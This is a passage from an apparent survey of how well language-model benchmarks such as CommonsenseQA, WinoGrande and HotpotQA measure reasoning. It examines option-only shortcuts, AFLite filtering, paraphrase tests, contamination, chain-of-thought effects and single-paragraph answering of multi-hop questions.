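Balepur and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to the options-only tests, which is that a model that answers without seeing the question may have inferred it from the options. A person who sees the options "solid", "liquid", "gas" and "wood" can tell that the question is probably about states of matter, which takes both knowledge and inference.

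The researchers first tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the tests. To check this, they kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline. This and two similar checks found almost no sign of memorisation, although they would have missed a model that remembered an answer's text but not its letter. The second was that some options look right on their own. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they compare options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better when they judged one ending at a time, as one would expect if the wrong endings can be recognised by their bad writing.

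Researchers tested whether models can infer the question by having each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Models did about as well this way as when they chose directly from the options. The researchers then examined 50 ARC items on which LLaMA 2 had reached the gold answer with this method. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) meant the same as the original. The researchers used a generous standard, counting any two questions that test the same knowledge as a match. For example, they matched a question about high demand for lumber and a low supply of trees with one about logging companies that don't replant.

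So some success from the answer options alone involves real inference, but not the inference the item was meant to test. A model that reconstructs a science question from its four answers shows some ability, but its score is no evidence that it can draw the right conclusion from the question as written. On more than half of the 43 items, LLaMA 2 found the gold answer after inferring a different question from the original.

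Another reply is that models that *can* answer without the question may still use it when they have it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this on 7,611 questions from six benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA. They looked for pairs of questions in which each one's correct answer closely matched a wrong option of the other, then gave both questions the same two options. One question might be about the sun and the other about rain, with "the sun" and "the rain" as the options for both. A model that looks only at the options will pick the same one each time and get exactly half right.

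This produced 820 questions. Twelve models ranked almost the same on them as on the original benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so only three or four pairs swapped. The similar rankings are good evidence that none of the twelve owed its rank to the options alone. They don't show that the original scores were accurate, because a shortcut that added ten points to every model's score would not change the ranking.

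### Filtering WinoGrande

WinoGrande's options are usually just two names or two nouns, which leaves little room for cues. When Chizhov and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B without the sentence, it scored 49.8%, which is chance. This result was close to inevitable and doesn't rule out shortcuts, because any cue would be in the sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed their filtering algorithm, AFLite, to find cues there without deciding in advance what they might be.

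1. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on 6,000 of the 53,000 validated questions and then discarded those questions.
2. They ran the other 47,000 through this model and saved the embedding of each one, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers, each on the embeddings of 10,000 randomly chosen questions, and had each classifier predict the answers to the rest. A linear classifier only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so it can learn simple patterns but not complicated ones.
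4. For every question, they calculated how often the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted the right answer.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest rates, as long as the rate was at least 75%.
6. They repeated steps 3 to 5 on the remaining questions until a round found fewer than 500 to remove.

Cutting the set from 47,000 questions to 12,282 took about 70 rounds, at 500 questions a round. In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". "Them" means the balls in the first version and the blocks in the second. A model can answer both by matching tone, since "loved" and "exciting" are positive while "ignored" and "dull" are negative. No single word reveals this pattern, so a filter that counts words would probably miss it.

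The algorithm detects whether an answer is easy to predict but not why. Another discarded pair says that William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because one of them was very weak. Matching tone gives the right answer here too, since "could only" and "weak" are both negative. But inferring that a weak climber would stick to easy walls is also the kind of reasoning WinoGrande is supposed to test. If RoBERTa's embeddings capture some of that reasoning, AFLite will remove the items it solves along with those that have a superficial cue, so the remaining benchmark is harder but not necessarily a purer test of reasoning.

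AFLite also leaves some cues in. It keeps patterns that let the classifiers predict an item 70% of the time, because that is below the threshold. It also keeps patterns that are too complicated for a linear classifier, or that RoBERTa's embeddings don't represent but a later model's would. Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how differently the embeddings were distributed for items with opposite answers. Filtering reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12, whereas removing items at random only reduced it to 2.51. But this check uses the same embeddings as the filter, so it can't detect cues they don't represent. A more independent check was to train RoBERTa on only the part of each sentence from just before the blank to the end. It scored 50.0% on the test set, the same as guessing, so that model could learn almost nothing about the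 answer from those words.

RoBERTa reached 79.1% on the test set after training on the full release of 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected, and 74.7% after training on 10,234. It stayed at chance when trained on only the 9,248 training questions that had passed the filter. This result is harder to interpret, because the rejected questions may have taught RoBERTa shortcuts that still work on the filtered test items, or they may have taught it what the task was, which is hard to learn from difficult examples alone.

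### Scoring twin sentences together

One weak point of WinoGrande is the sentences whose paired sentence was removed by the AFLite filter. Suppose a model always picks the name that comes first. In the pair about Robert and Samuel, it picks "Robert" whether the sentence has "less" or "more", so it gets one right and one wrong, which reveals the bias. If the filter has removed the sentence with "more", the model is tested only on the one with "less" and gets it right.

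Elazar and colleagues therefore propose giving a point only when a model gets both twins right. The score of a group of related items is the lowest score on any of them:

group score = min(score on item 1, score on item 2, …).

When two-option items are scored in pairs and both answers must be right, chance falls from 50% to 25%. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 78.3% on the development set, where only 568 of the 1,267 items had their twin. On those 568, it scored 71.5% when items were scored one at a time and 58.5% when they were scored as pairs. These figures imply that it scored about 84% on the 699 items without a twin. Those items were easier for the model, but the scores don't show whether shortcuts were the reason.

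The pair scores reveal more about the model's behavior than the single-sentence scores. The model got both sentences right in 166 of the 284 pairs, one right in 74 and neither in 44. Since the correct answer differs between the two sentences in a pair, getting exactly one right means choosing the same option twice. So in about a quarter of the pairs, changing the crucial word did not change the model's choice.

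However, RoBERTa's fall from 71.5% on single sentences to 58.5% on pairs does not by itself show that it used shortcuts. A model that solved 44% of the pairs and guessed at random on every other sentence would score 72% on single sentences and 58% on pairs, almost exactly what RoBERTa scored. Most of the fall occurs because scoring by pairs gives less credit for lucky guesses. That alone justifies scoring by pairs, since 58.5%, with chance at 25%, is harder to mistake for near-human performance than 78.3% is.

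Elazar and colleagues also looked for remaining cues by deleting the two candidates from each sentence, so the classic example becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still got 31.1% of WinoGrande pairs right, compared with 40.4% for the original Winograd schemas. When it saw only the clause containing the pronoun, the figures were 22.3% and 33.9%. WinoGrande therefore has fewer of these cues than the expert-written schemas, probably in part because of AFLite. Elazar and colleagues regard anything above 25% as a sign of shortcuts because the shortened sentences are nonsense. But a person who knows that the candidates are a trophy and a suitcase could still guess what doesn't fit into what, just as models can sometimes guess a missing question from its options.

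To test what models knew before any training on WinoGrande, they reversed the task by replacing the pronoun with the right candidate and having the model choose between the two words that distinguish the twin sentences, such as "large" and "small". They kept only items in which each of these words was a single token, so length could not affect the choice. None of the six models, all from 2018 or 2019, got more than 21% of WinoGrande pairs right. They infer that RoBERTa's later success came mostly from its training on WinoGrande, and argue that this is a poor way to acquire common sense because no training set can cover every everyday fact. This reasoning applies to models of that size and period, and doesn't settle what a much larger model can learn from ordinary text.

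### Moving the blank to the end

If a model reasons its way to an answer, rewording the sentence without changing its meaning should make little difference. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) rewords WinoGrande's validation (development) set so that the blank comes at the end of each sentence. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, proposed versions of each sentence. The researchers picked the best version of each and had to edit 433 by hand. They removed 82 of the 1,267 items as defective, some for bad grammar and some because word associations gave the answer away, leaving 1,185.

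All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the reworded items.

| Model | WinoGrande | WinoWhat | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| OPT 13B | 65% | 56% | 9 |
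| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 11 |

They also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge required: physical, social, numerical, spatial or temporal. Scores fell in nearly every category, although OPT 1.3B, a small Meta model from 2022, gained five points on both spatial and temporal items. They conclude that WinoGrande leads people to overestimate how well models reason, and that the models may instead rely on quirks of the dataset or on memory.

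### Had the models seen the items before?

Gevers and colleagues tested the memory explanation by searching for the validation items in two public collections of training text. They found none in the Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, yet the largest Pythia model's score still fell from 63% to 52%. They found 22 items (1.7% of the set) in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for the first LLaMA models. Each appeared once, in an academic paper that quoted it as an example.

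The four LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22 items than on the rest, with p-values from 0.054 to 0.267. This is weak evidence that memory had no effect, because 22 items are too few to detect a moderate advantage and the lowest p-value is only just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better argument is that 22 items are too few to change the total much. LLaMA 1 65B scored 77% overall. If it had got all 22 right from memory, and would otherwise have got 77% of them, memory would have raised its total by only 0.4 points, whereas its total fell by 10 points.

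They then reworded 100 of the original Winograd schemas, which are widely available online, and 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public. Rewording lowered the ten models' accuracy on the Winograd schemas by between 18 and 32 points, with LLaMA 2 70B falling from 88% to 66%. On the private test items, LLaMA 2 70B fell from 79% to 70%, close to its result on the validation set. The larger losses on the famous schemas fit with memorisation, but the loss on items that models are unlikely to have seen must have some other cause. The individual figures are rough because one standard error is four or five points with 100 items, and OPT 6.7B improved by four points on the private items. Searching for exact text also misses reworded copies and anything that developers added in later stages of training.

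### The scoring rule changed too

Memory explains little of the drop on WinoGrande, but the drop doesn't necessarily show that the models failed to reason, because Gevers and colleagues also changed which words they scored when they moved the blank. In one item, a hungry child was screaming after dropping a baby bottle and a toy, and the ___ stopped his crying. For the original wording, they put each option in the blank and added up the log-likelihoods of the words after it, a method called partial evaluation. The model is right if "stopped his crying" is more probable after "baby bottle" than after "toy". The scored words are the same for both options, so the options' length and frequency don't directly affect the score.

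A paraphrase in the WinoWhat style might end "what stopped his crying was the ___". No words follow the blank, so the score has to come from the option itself. The sum for "baby bottle" includes at least two tokens, while the sum for "toy" may include only one. The length and frequency effects from the "waterfall" example both apply here. A model could represent the situation equally well in both versions and still score lower on the paraphrase.

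Gevers and colleagues argue that the new scoring rule is better. Partial evaluation rewards whichever option makes the rest of the sentence read naturally, which is not quite the same as knowing what the blank refers to. They may be right that this made the old scores too high. But they acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the scoring, and that some of the paraphrases sound less natural than the originals.

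Some paraphrases may also have changed the answer. Gevers and colleagues gave the five models sample paraphrases to imitate. In one sample, the original sentence says that Jill bought a new dress but wore an old hat, figuring that the ___ would be less noticeable. The paraphrase ends with "the more noticeable item would be the ___", which changes the right answer from the hat to the dress. Three of the researchers rated 100 finished paraphrases for grammar and the position of the blank, but they did not check whether the gold answer still held. Reversed answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop. They would lower a model's accuracy from 78% to 70% on their own only if about one paraphrase in seven were reversed, and people had read every paraphrase before accepting it.

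The scores on the original wording show how much the testing procedure can matter. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% here, eight points below the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, while Google reported 83.7% for the 27B model on WinoGrande. That gap of almost 18 points is larger than any drop in the table, though it is unclear whether Google used the same items or scoring method.

The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the size of the drops is no guide to current systems. To isolate the effect of wording, Gevers and colleagues plan a third version of the items that changes the wording without moving the blank, so partial evaluation would still apply. A simpler check with current models is to ask the WinoGrande and WinoWhat versions as ordinary questions and grade the written answers, so that option length and word frequency no longer affect the score directly.

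## Does a wrong commonsense answer show missing knowledge or failed inference?

A wrong answer on CommonsenseQA or WinoGrande doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to apply it, because these benchmarks don't supply the facts and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. If a model gets a HotpotQA question wrong with both gold paragraphs in its prompt, a researcher can at least confirm that it had the facts.

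Testing the model on the fact by itself is of limited help, because a model can reach the same answer through knowledge or inference. A model trained on text saying that nothing lives on the moon can rule out the moon as a home for animals without inferring anything. If another model's training text never mentioned this, it could still infer it from the moon's lack of air, and both models would appear to have stored the same fact.

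### The inference in "Where do all animals live?"

This CommonsenseQA question about where all animals can live requires inference, although it looks like pure recall. The options are the moon, fairgrounds, the surface of the earth, a meadow and zoos. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The model assumes that all animals can live in one of the places and rejects that place if the assumption leads to a contradiction. The moon fails because animals need air and water. Fairgrounds, meadows and zoos fail because each is home to only some animals, which leaves the surface of the earth.

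The correct answer depends on the word "all", since "zoos" and "meadow" would both be reasonable answers to "Where do animals live?" A model that chooses "zoos" very probably encodes the fact that wild animals exist, so the error is more likely to come from failing to account for "all" than from a missing fact. But a strict reader could reject the gold answer too, because fish live in the sea and moles live underground. It is correct only if "surface" is read loosely enough to include both places.

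A model may also have a fact but fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually complete it in its original context, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but such models could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out reasoning. Writing out reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly. Many of these facts are obscure, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so failed recall is probably rarer for everyday facts. When recall does fail, the wrong answer looks the same as one caused by missing knowledge.

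### Asking for the facts separately

In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023), Bian, Han and colleagues made an early attempt to separate having knowledge from using it. They took ten CommonsenseQA questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and ten that it had got wrong. They asked it what knowledge each question required, then asked it about each piece of that knowledge. Its descriptions were 100% accurate for the questions it had answered correctly and 84% accurate for those it had got wrong, so it usually had the facts it said it needed.

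Putting those descriptions in front of the questions corrected only two of the ten wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Explanations written by people corrected more of the ten, four with one published collection and eight with another. People wrote these explanations to justify a known answer, so some of the corrections may have come from hints in the wording.

One failure that is easier to interpret came on a question asking what would *not* be true about a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its general shape. The explanation supplied was that air can't stay in an object with a hole, which points to "full of air". ChatGPT chose "punctured", explaining that a ball with a hole is punctured and lets air escape. It had the relevant fact but answered as if the word "not" were missing.

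### Counting the facts in a reasoning path

Lian and colleagues tried to automate the same separation. Their framework, ReComSBench, gives each question a difficulty score based on how many facts a model writes down while working out the answer.

1. Llama 3.1 8B writes several reasoning paths for a question, and the researchers keep only those that end at the gold answer.
2. A language model breaks each remaining path into short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
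3. The path with the fewest facts becomes the reference path.
4. The researchers remove facts that the question already contains. The number left is the question's difficulty.

If K(S) is the set of facts in a path S, K(Q) the set in the question Q, and S* the reference path, then

K_prior = K(S*) \ K(Q) and d(Q) = |K_prior|,

where the backslash means "without". Lian and colleagues sorted the validation questions by d and compared the easiest third with the hardest. Answering directly, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1% on the easiest third of CommonsenseQA and 59.3% on the hardest.

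They then measured Knowledge Balanced Accuracy (KBA), which is a model's accuracy when each question comes with its list of facts:

KBA = (1/N) Σ I[argmax_A P(A | Qᵢ + K_prior,ᵢ) = gold answerᵢ].

Here N is the number of questions, and I is 1 if the most probable option A is the gold answer and 0 if it isn't. The facts helped the four models in quite different ways:

| CommonsenseQA | Easiest third | With facts | Hardest third | With facts |
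|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 66.0% | 43.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 87.8% | 59.3% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 71.0% | 75.9% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 83.1% | 67.7% | 82.9% |

Lian and colleagues take a large improvement on easy questions as a sign that a model lacked knowledge, and a large improvement on hard ones as a sign that it reasoned poorly. By that interpretation, Llama 2 mainly lacked knowledge and the two newer models mainly had trouble reasoning. The gap between easy and hard questions widened from 8.9 to 15.4 points for Llama 2 but nearly vanished for Gemma 2.

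A benefit from supplied facts can indicate weak reasoning because the lists contain conclusions as well as premises, so a model given a list no longer has to do the reasoning. This is also the method's main weakness. For the animals question, the new facts include that the surface of the Earth "satisfies universal habitat conditions", which rephrases the gold answer. An example from OpenBookQA, a benchmark of elementary science questions, asks why a chair slides more easily over a wooden floor than over carpet. The right option is that wood "has less roughness", and the supplied facts include "wooden floor is smooth" and "carpeted floor is not smooth". A model can match these to the option without using anything it knows about friction.

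The researchers chose reference paths that all end at the gold answer, so the facts in them tend to favour that answer, even when it is debatable. Llama 3.1's rise from 59.3% to 80.9% on the hardest third therefore shows that it can choose the gold answer when given enough help. It doesn't show whether the help replaced a missing fact, replaced an inference or revealed which option the question writer preferred.

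### What the number of facts measures

The difficulty score counts unnecessary facts and can vary with the model that lists them. Lian and colleagues plot averages of roughly 8 to 16 facts per question, whereas Talmor and colleagues found that a person needs fewer than two commonsense skills for a typical CommonsenseQA question. Facts and skills are different units, but many of the extra facts are padding. The list for the wooden floor has ten entries, one of which only repeats that a chair slides more easily over wood. When Gemma 2 wrote the list, it had seven entries.

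A model may also write more when a question is obscure, or when it has to argue for one of several defensible options. To justify "have fun" over "pass time" in the question about watching a film with friends, it would need to add assumptions about the evening, and each would count as a fact. Rare knowledge and ambiguous questions could therefore partly explain the low accuracy on "hard" questions.

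Even taking the shortest successful path can create a link between the number of facts and accuracy. Suppose Llama 3.1 writes five paths per question, and their lengths vary at random between 8 and 16 facts. If all five reach the gold answer, the shortest will have about 9.3 facts on average. If only one does, the average is 12. Questions the model usually gets right would then look easier even if the number of facts had nothing to do with inference.

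Two checks support the method. Gemma 2's accuracy also fell as the count rose, by 19.6 points on CommonsenseQA, so the pattern isn't limited to the model that produced the counts. The overall trends were also similar when Gemma 2 generated the facts. But a question that is obscure or ambiguous for one model is likely to be so for another, so these checks can't rule out obscurity or ambiguity as the cause. Human annotation offers less support than it could have, because the annotators saw the models' facts before writing their own. In the wooden floor example, all seven human facts appear word for word in one of the two models' lists.

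### Repeated attempts and shared facts

ReComSBench has two further metrics, which are meant to measure reasoning more directly. Marginal Sampling Gain (MSG) is the benefit of one more attempt. If Acc(K) is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in K attempts, then

MSG(K) = Acc(K) − Acc(K − 1).

Llama 3.1 answered 71.0% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly on its first attempt and 88.7% correctly at least once in five attempts. The second through fifth attempts added 9.4, 4.0, 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points. Lian and colleagues treat high accuracy with small gains as a sign of confident reasoning. But blind guessing among five options would succeed on 20% of questions at the first attempt and 67% within five, so a large gain can come from luck. Gains can also be small because a model repeats the same mistake.

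The Knowledge Coverage Ratio (KCR) is the share of the reference facts that also appear in another reasoning path S:

KCR(S) = |K(S) ∩ K_prior| / |K_prior|.

A separate language model judges whether two facts are similar enough to count as the same. Paths that reached the right answer had a higher median ratio than those that didn't, but this is partly circular, because the reference facts come from a path that also reached it. In a harder test, Lian and colleagues paired right and wrong answers that had similar reasoning, with 100 pairs per benchmark. KCR was correct 54.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a standard measure of text similarity. If that figure pools all 400 pairs, it is less than two standard errors above chance.

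### How many items concern common sense?

The type of knowledge an item requires might also help explain a wrong answer. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, distinguish commonsense knowledge, which people pick up from experience and rarely write down, from "referenced" knowledge, which they can look up. That mountains are high is commonsense knowledge, while the height of Mount Fuji and the definition of a mountain are referenced knowledge. Three postgraduate researchers labeled 100 CommonsenseQA items and agreed fairly well (average Cohen's kappa of 0.70). The majority label was "referenced" for 27% of the items, with a margin of error of nine points.

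Do and colleagues then labeled 300 items and tested four models. On CommonsenseQA, all four did worse on the commonsense items, by 1.0 point for ChatGPT, 5.1 for Gemini Pro, 7.0 for Mixtral and 7.3 for Llama 2. The researchers suggest that reasoning is harder for models than retrieving memories.

They argue that people write down referenced facts more often and more consistently than commonsense ones. The gap may therefore reflect missing knowledge instead, because a model would have had less opportunity to learn commonsense facts. The gap is also too small to be strong evidence. If about 27% of the 300 items are referenced, the standard error of each difference is five or six percentage points.

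The labels also don't show which items require inference, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. A question about a dictionary definition may involve ruling out four options, while the fact that mountains are high may answer another question directly.

### What written reasoning adds

Another approach is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. If errors come mostly from failed inference, working in steps should correct many of them. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared direct answers with written reasoning for 14 models on 20 datasets. Averaged over the models, their results were:

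| | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.9% | −1.3 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8% | 74.1% | +2.3 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 |
| All five commonsense datasets | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |
| Mathematics datasets | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |

Nine of the 14 models did worse on CommonsenseQA when they wrote out their reasoning, while ten did better on WinoGrande.

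To find out why written reasoning helps so much in mathematics, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. Models first wrote a short program to solve a word problem. Answering directly from the program usually gave only part of the benefit, working through the program in writing gave more, and having a computer run it generally helped most. Writing therefore seems to help mainly by letting models keep track of many small operations, and a question about where to catch water in a cup involves few of them.

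Research on newer models also finds small or inconsistent gains from reasoning on everyday questions. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on Tang's trick questions by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on questions about what people believe and intend. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most comparisons on a third.

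Even a large gain might not come from better inference, because writing out reasoning also helps models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning improved answers to simple factual questions with no steps to work through, partly because writing down related facts helped the model retrieve the right one. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.9 points.

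### Why the gain is small

The simplest explanation is that most commonsense items need little inference. The results on StrategyQA support this, since its questions are designed to require several unstated steps and it gained more than CommonsenseQA or WinoGrande. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) also supports it. The paper tested the same Qwen 3 models with and without thinking. The two modes did about equally well on single-step questions, but thinking clearly helped when models had to combine several steps.

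However, a small gain from written reasoning can't prove that a question needs little inference. Sprague and colleagues also found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a benchmark built to require multi-hop reasoning. Models may do some inference internally before writing anything. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, to immediately give the answer it would otherwise reach after thinking. On almost 11,000 questions from ten fields, its accuracy without written thinking rose from 73.8% to 79.2%, nearly matching the 79.5% it had reached with thinking. The trained model may have learned to make the inferences internally, or it may have learned associations that lead to the same answers.

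Experiments on models' internal states leave the same doubt. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adjusted one internal state of Llama 3.1 8B before it answered. Average accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. But they built each adjustment from states sorted by whether they led to the correct answer, so the gold answer helped shape it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that written steps always produce the answer that follows them. Written reasoning left average accuracy on social questions almost unchanged but raised it by about ten points on logic questions. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state towards "yes" on a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer.

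Contested items could also limit the gain from written reasoning, but only for strong models. Llama 2 7B scored 54.6% on CommonsenseQA when it answered directly, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet written reasoning lowered its score to 49.4%. GPT-4o scored 87.3%, close to the 89–93% estimated earlier for a perfect reasoner faced with contested items. Such a model may even lose points by reasoning carefully when the gold answer depends on a loose everyday reading. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models matched everyday judgements much less often when those judgements departed from formal logic. If a perfect reasoner would lose 7 to 11 points on contested items, these items could account for more than half of GPT-4o's wrong answers, and those errors would show neither missing knowledge nor failed inference.

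## Do HotpotQA questions require combining two documents?

HotpotQA supplies the facts that CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande leave out, so in principle it can test how well a model combines them. But a right answer is evidence that the model combined facts only if the question needs both gold paragraphs, and researchers disagree widely about how many questions do. Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that 92 needed multi-hop reasoning, six needed only one paragraph and two were unanswerable. Min, Wallace and colleagues read 100 bridge questions from the development set for *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) and concluded that only 27 needed both paragraphs.

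The two studies judged questions against different text, which matters more to this gap than the mix of question types. Yang and colleagues used each question's two gold paragraphs, whereas Min and colleagues used all ten paragraphs that a model receives. A question can describe two steps even though the supplied text lets a reader skip one of them. The mix of question types explains little of the gap because, although Yang and colleagues' sample included 27 comparison questions, at least 89% of the others were still multi-hop by their count.

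### Ten paragraphs and one animal

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. The gold answer is "pygmy chimpanzee". One gold paragraph says that the Lomako Forest Reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, protects the habitat of bonobo apes. The other says that the bonobo was "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee".

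The search for the eight distractor paragraphs seems to have matched mainly on "Réserve Naturelle", because it returned nature reserves in France and the French Caribbean, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, two small islands and a French commune known for its fossils. One of the islands has goats, but none of the eight paragraphs is about an animal. A reader looking for an animal's former name therefore has only one paragraph to check, and can find the answer without learning what lives in the reserve. In the full wiki setting, which has millions of paragraphs, many animals have former names, so the reader would need the first hop to choose between them.

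Min and colleagues sorted their 100 bridge questions by what made a one-paragraph answer possible:

| Kind of bridge question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs needed | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology (the ten paragraphs describe several universities) |
| Weak distractor paragraphs | 35% | The government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer (only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a post) |
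| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| One hop as written | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison |
| Wrong or ambiguous gold answer | 4% | |

Better distractor paragraphs could turn the 35% into real two-hop questions. That would raise the multi-hop share to only 62%, well below 89%, so the two teams must also have disagreed about when a question requires a paragraph. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can name him and ignore the detail about shipbuilding. Yang and colleagues give a similar question, about which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra", as an example of multi-hop reasoning. One gold paragraph gives Dave Parker's nickname and the other lists him as a Pirate. The nickname is enough to find the answer, but confirming both facts takes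 both paragraphs.

Both standards are reasonable, but HotpotQA's answer score depends only on finding the answer. Questions like the one about "The Cobra" made up 15% of the development sample and 32% of a sample that was easy for Yang and colleagues' 2018 model. We would expect this difference if the model often needed only one of the two properties.

### A model that can't combine paragraphs

Min and colleagues tested how well a model could answer HotpotQA questions without combining information from different paragraphs. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to read the question with a single paragraph and produce a possible answer, along with a score for how likely it was that the paragraph contained no answer. The system processed each of the ten paragraphs separately and kept the answer from the one with the lowest no-answer score.

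The single-paragraph model reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development set. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.76 on the hidden test set. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word, the single-paragraph model still scored 52.13. For the bonobo question, those words are "What is the former name", which are enough for a reader to pick out the right paragraph.

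The single-paragraph model guesses some answers correctly and earns partial credit on others, so its F1 of 67 is not the percentage of questions that one paragraph can answer. Comparison questions are especially easy to guess, since many have only two possible answers. They make up about 21% of the development set, and the model averaged about 58 F1 on them, so its F1 on bridge questions must have been about 70. This is close to the 69% of bridge questions that Min and colleagues classified by hand as answerable from one paragraph, although the match may be partly luck.

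They also tested graduate students in language processing on 200 bridge questions. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the answer paragraph, and scored 82.06. This loss of about five points is smaller than the hand-sorting would predict. If 27% of these questions really needed the missing paragraph, the second group must have scored about 68 on them without it, which is too high to explain by lucky guesses between two or three universities. Some students may have known the missing fact. The groups also contained different people, so a stronger second group could have hidden part of the loss.

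Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, had a model score each sentence without seeing the others. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks in what city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A reader is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group and then find that it is based in Delhi, but the sentence about the group contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% probably overstates how many questions such a model could answer. The same method found the answer sentence for 88.0% of questions in SQuAD, a benchmark whose questions mostly need one sentence, so this shortcut is somewhat less effective on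 HotpotQA.

Chen and Durrett also converted HotpotQA to multiple choice, adding nine wrong options drawn at random from the names in the documents. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a model that also read the documents. The wrong options were not carefully chosen, but the result is a reason to be wary of converting HotpotQA to multiple choice to make it easier to grade.

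### Comparison questions

The single-paragraph model had much more trouble with comparison questions. Min and colleagues sorted these with a set of rules and classed 45% as needing a fact about both things being compared, as in whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first. The model's F1 on this group was 54.46, close to what guessing between two names would give.

Another 36% need both paragraphs only if the first doesn't answer the question. For example, a reader asked whether *Hot Rod* and *The Memory of Our People* are both magazines can stop after learning that one of them isn't. The model scored 56.16 on these questions.

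Most of the remaining comparisons were of the kind Yang and colleagues had tried to avoid with their Iron Maiden and AC/DC example. One asks which of two writers was from England, and either writer's paragraph is enough to answer it. Such questions made up 17% of comparisons, and the model scored 70.54 on them. Comparison questions are therefore better evidence of two-document reasoning than bridge questions, if researchers report them separately and allow for the high rate of lucky guesses.

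### Choosing harder distractor paragraphs

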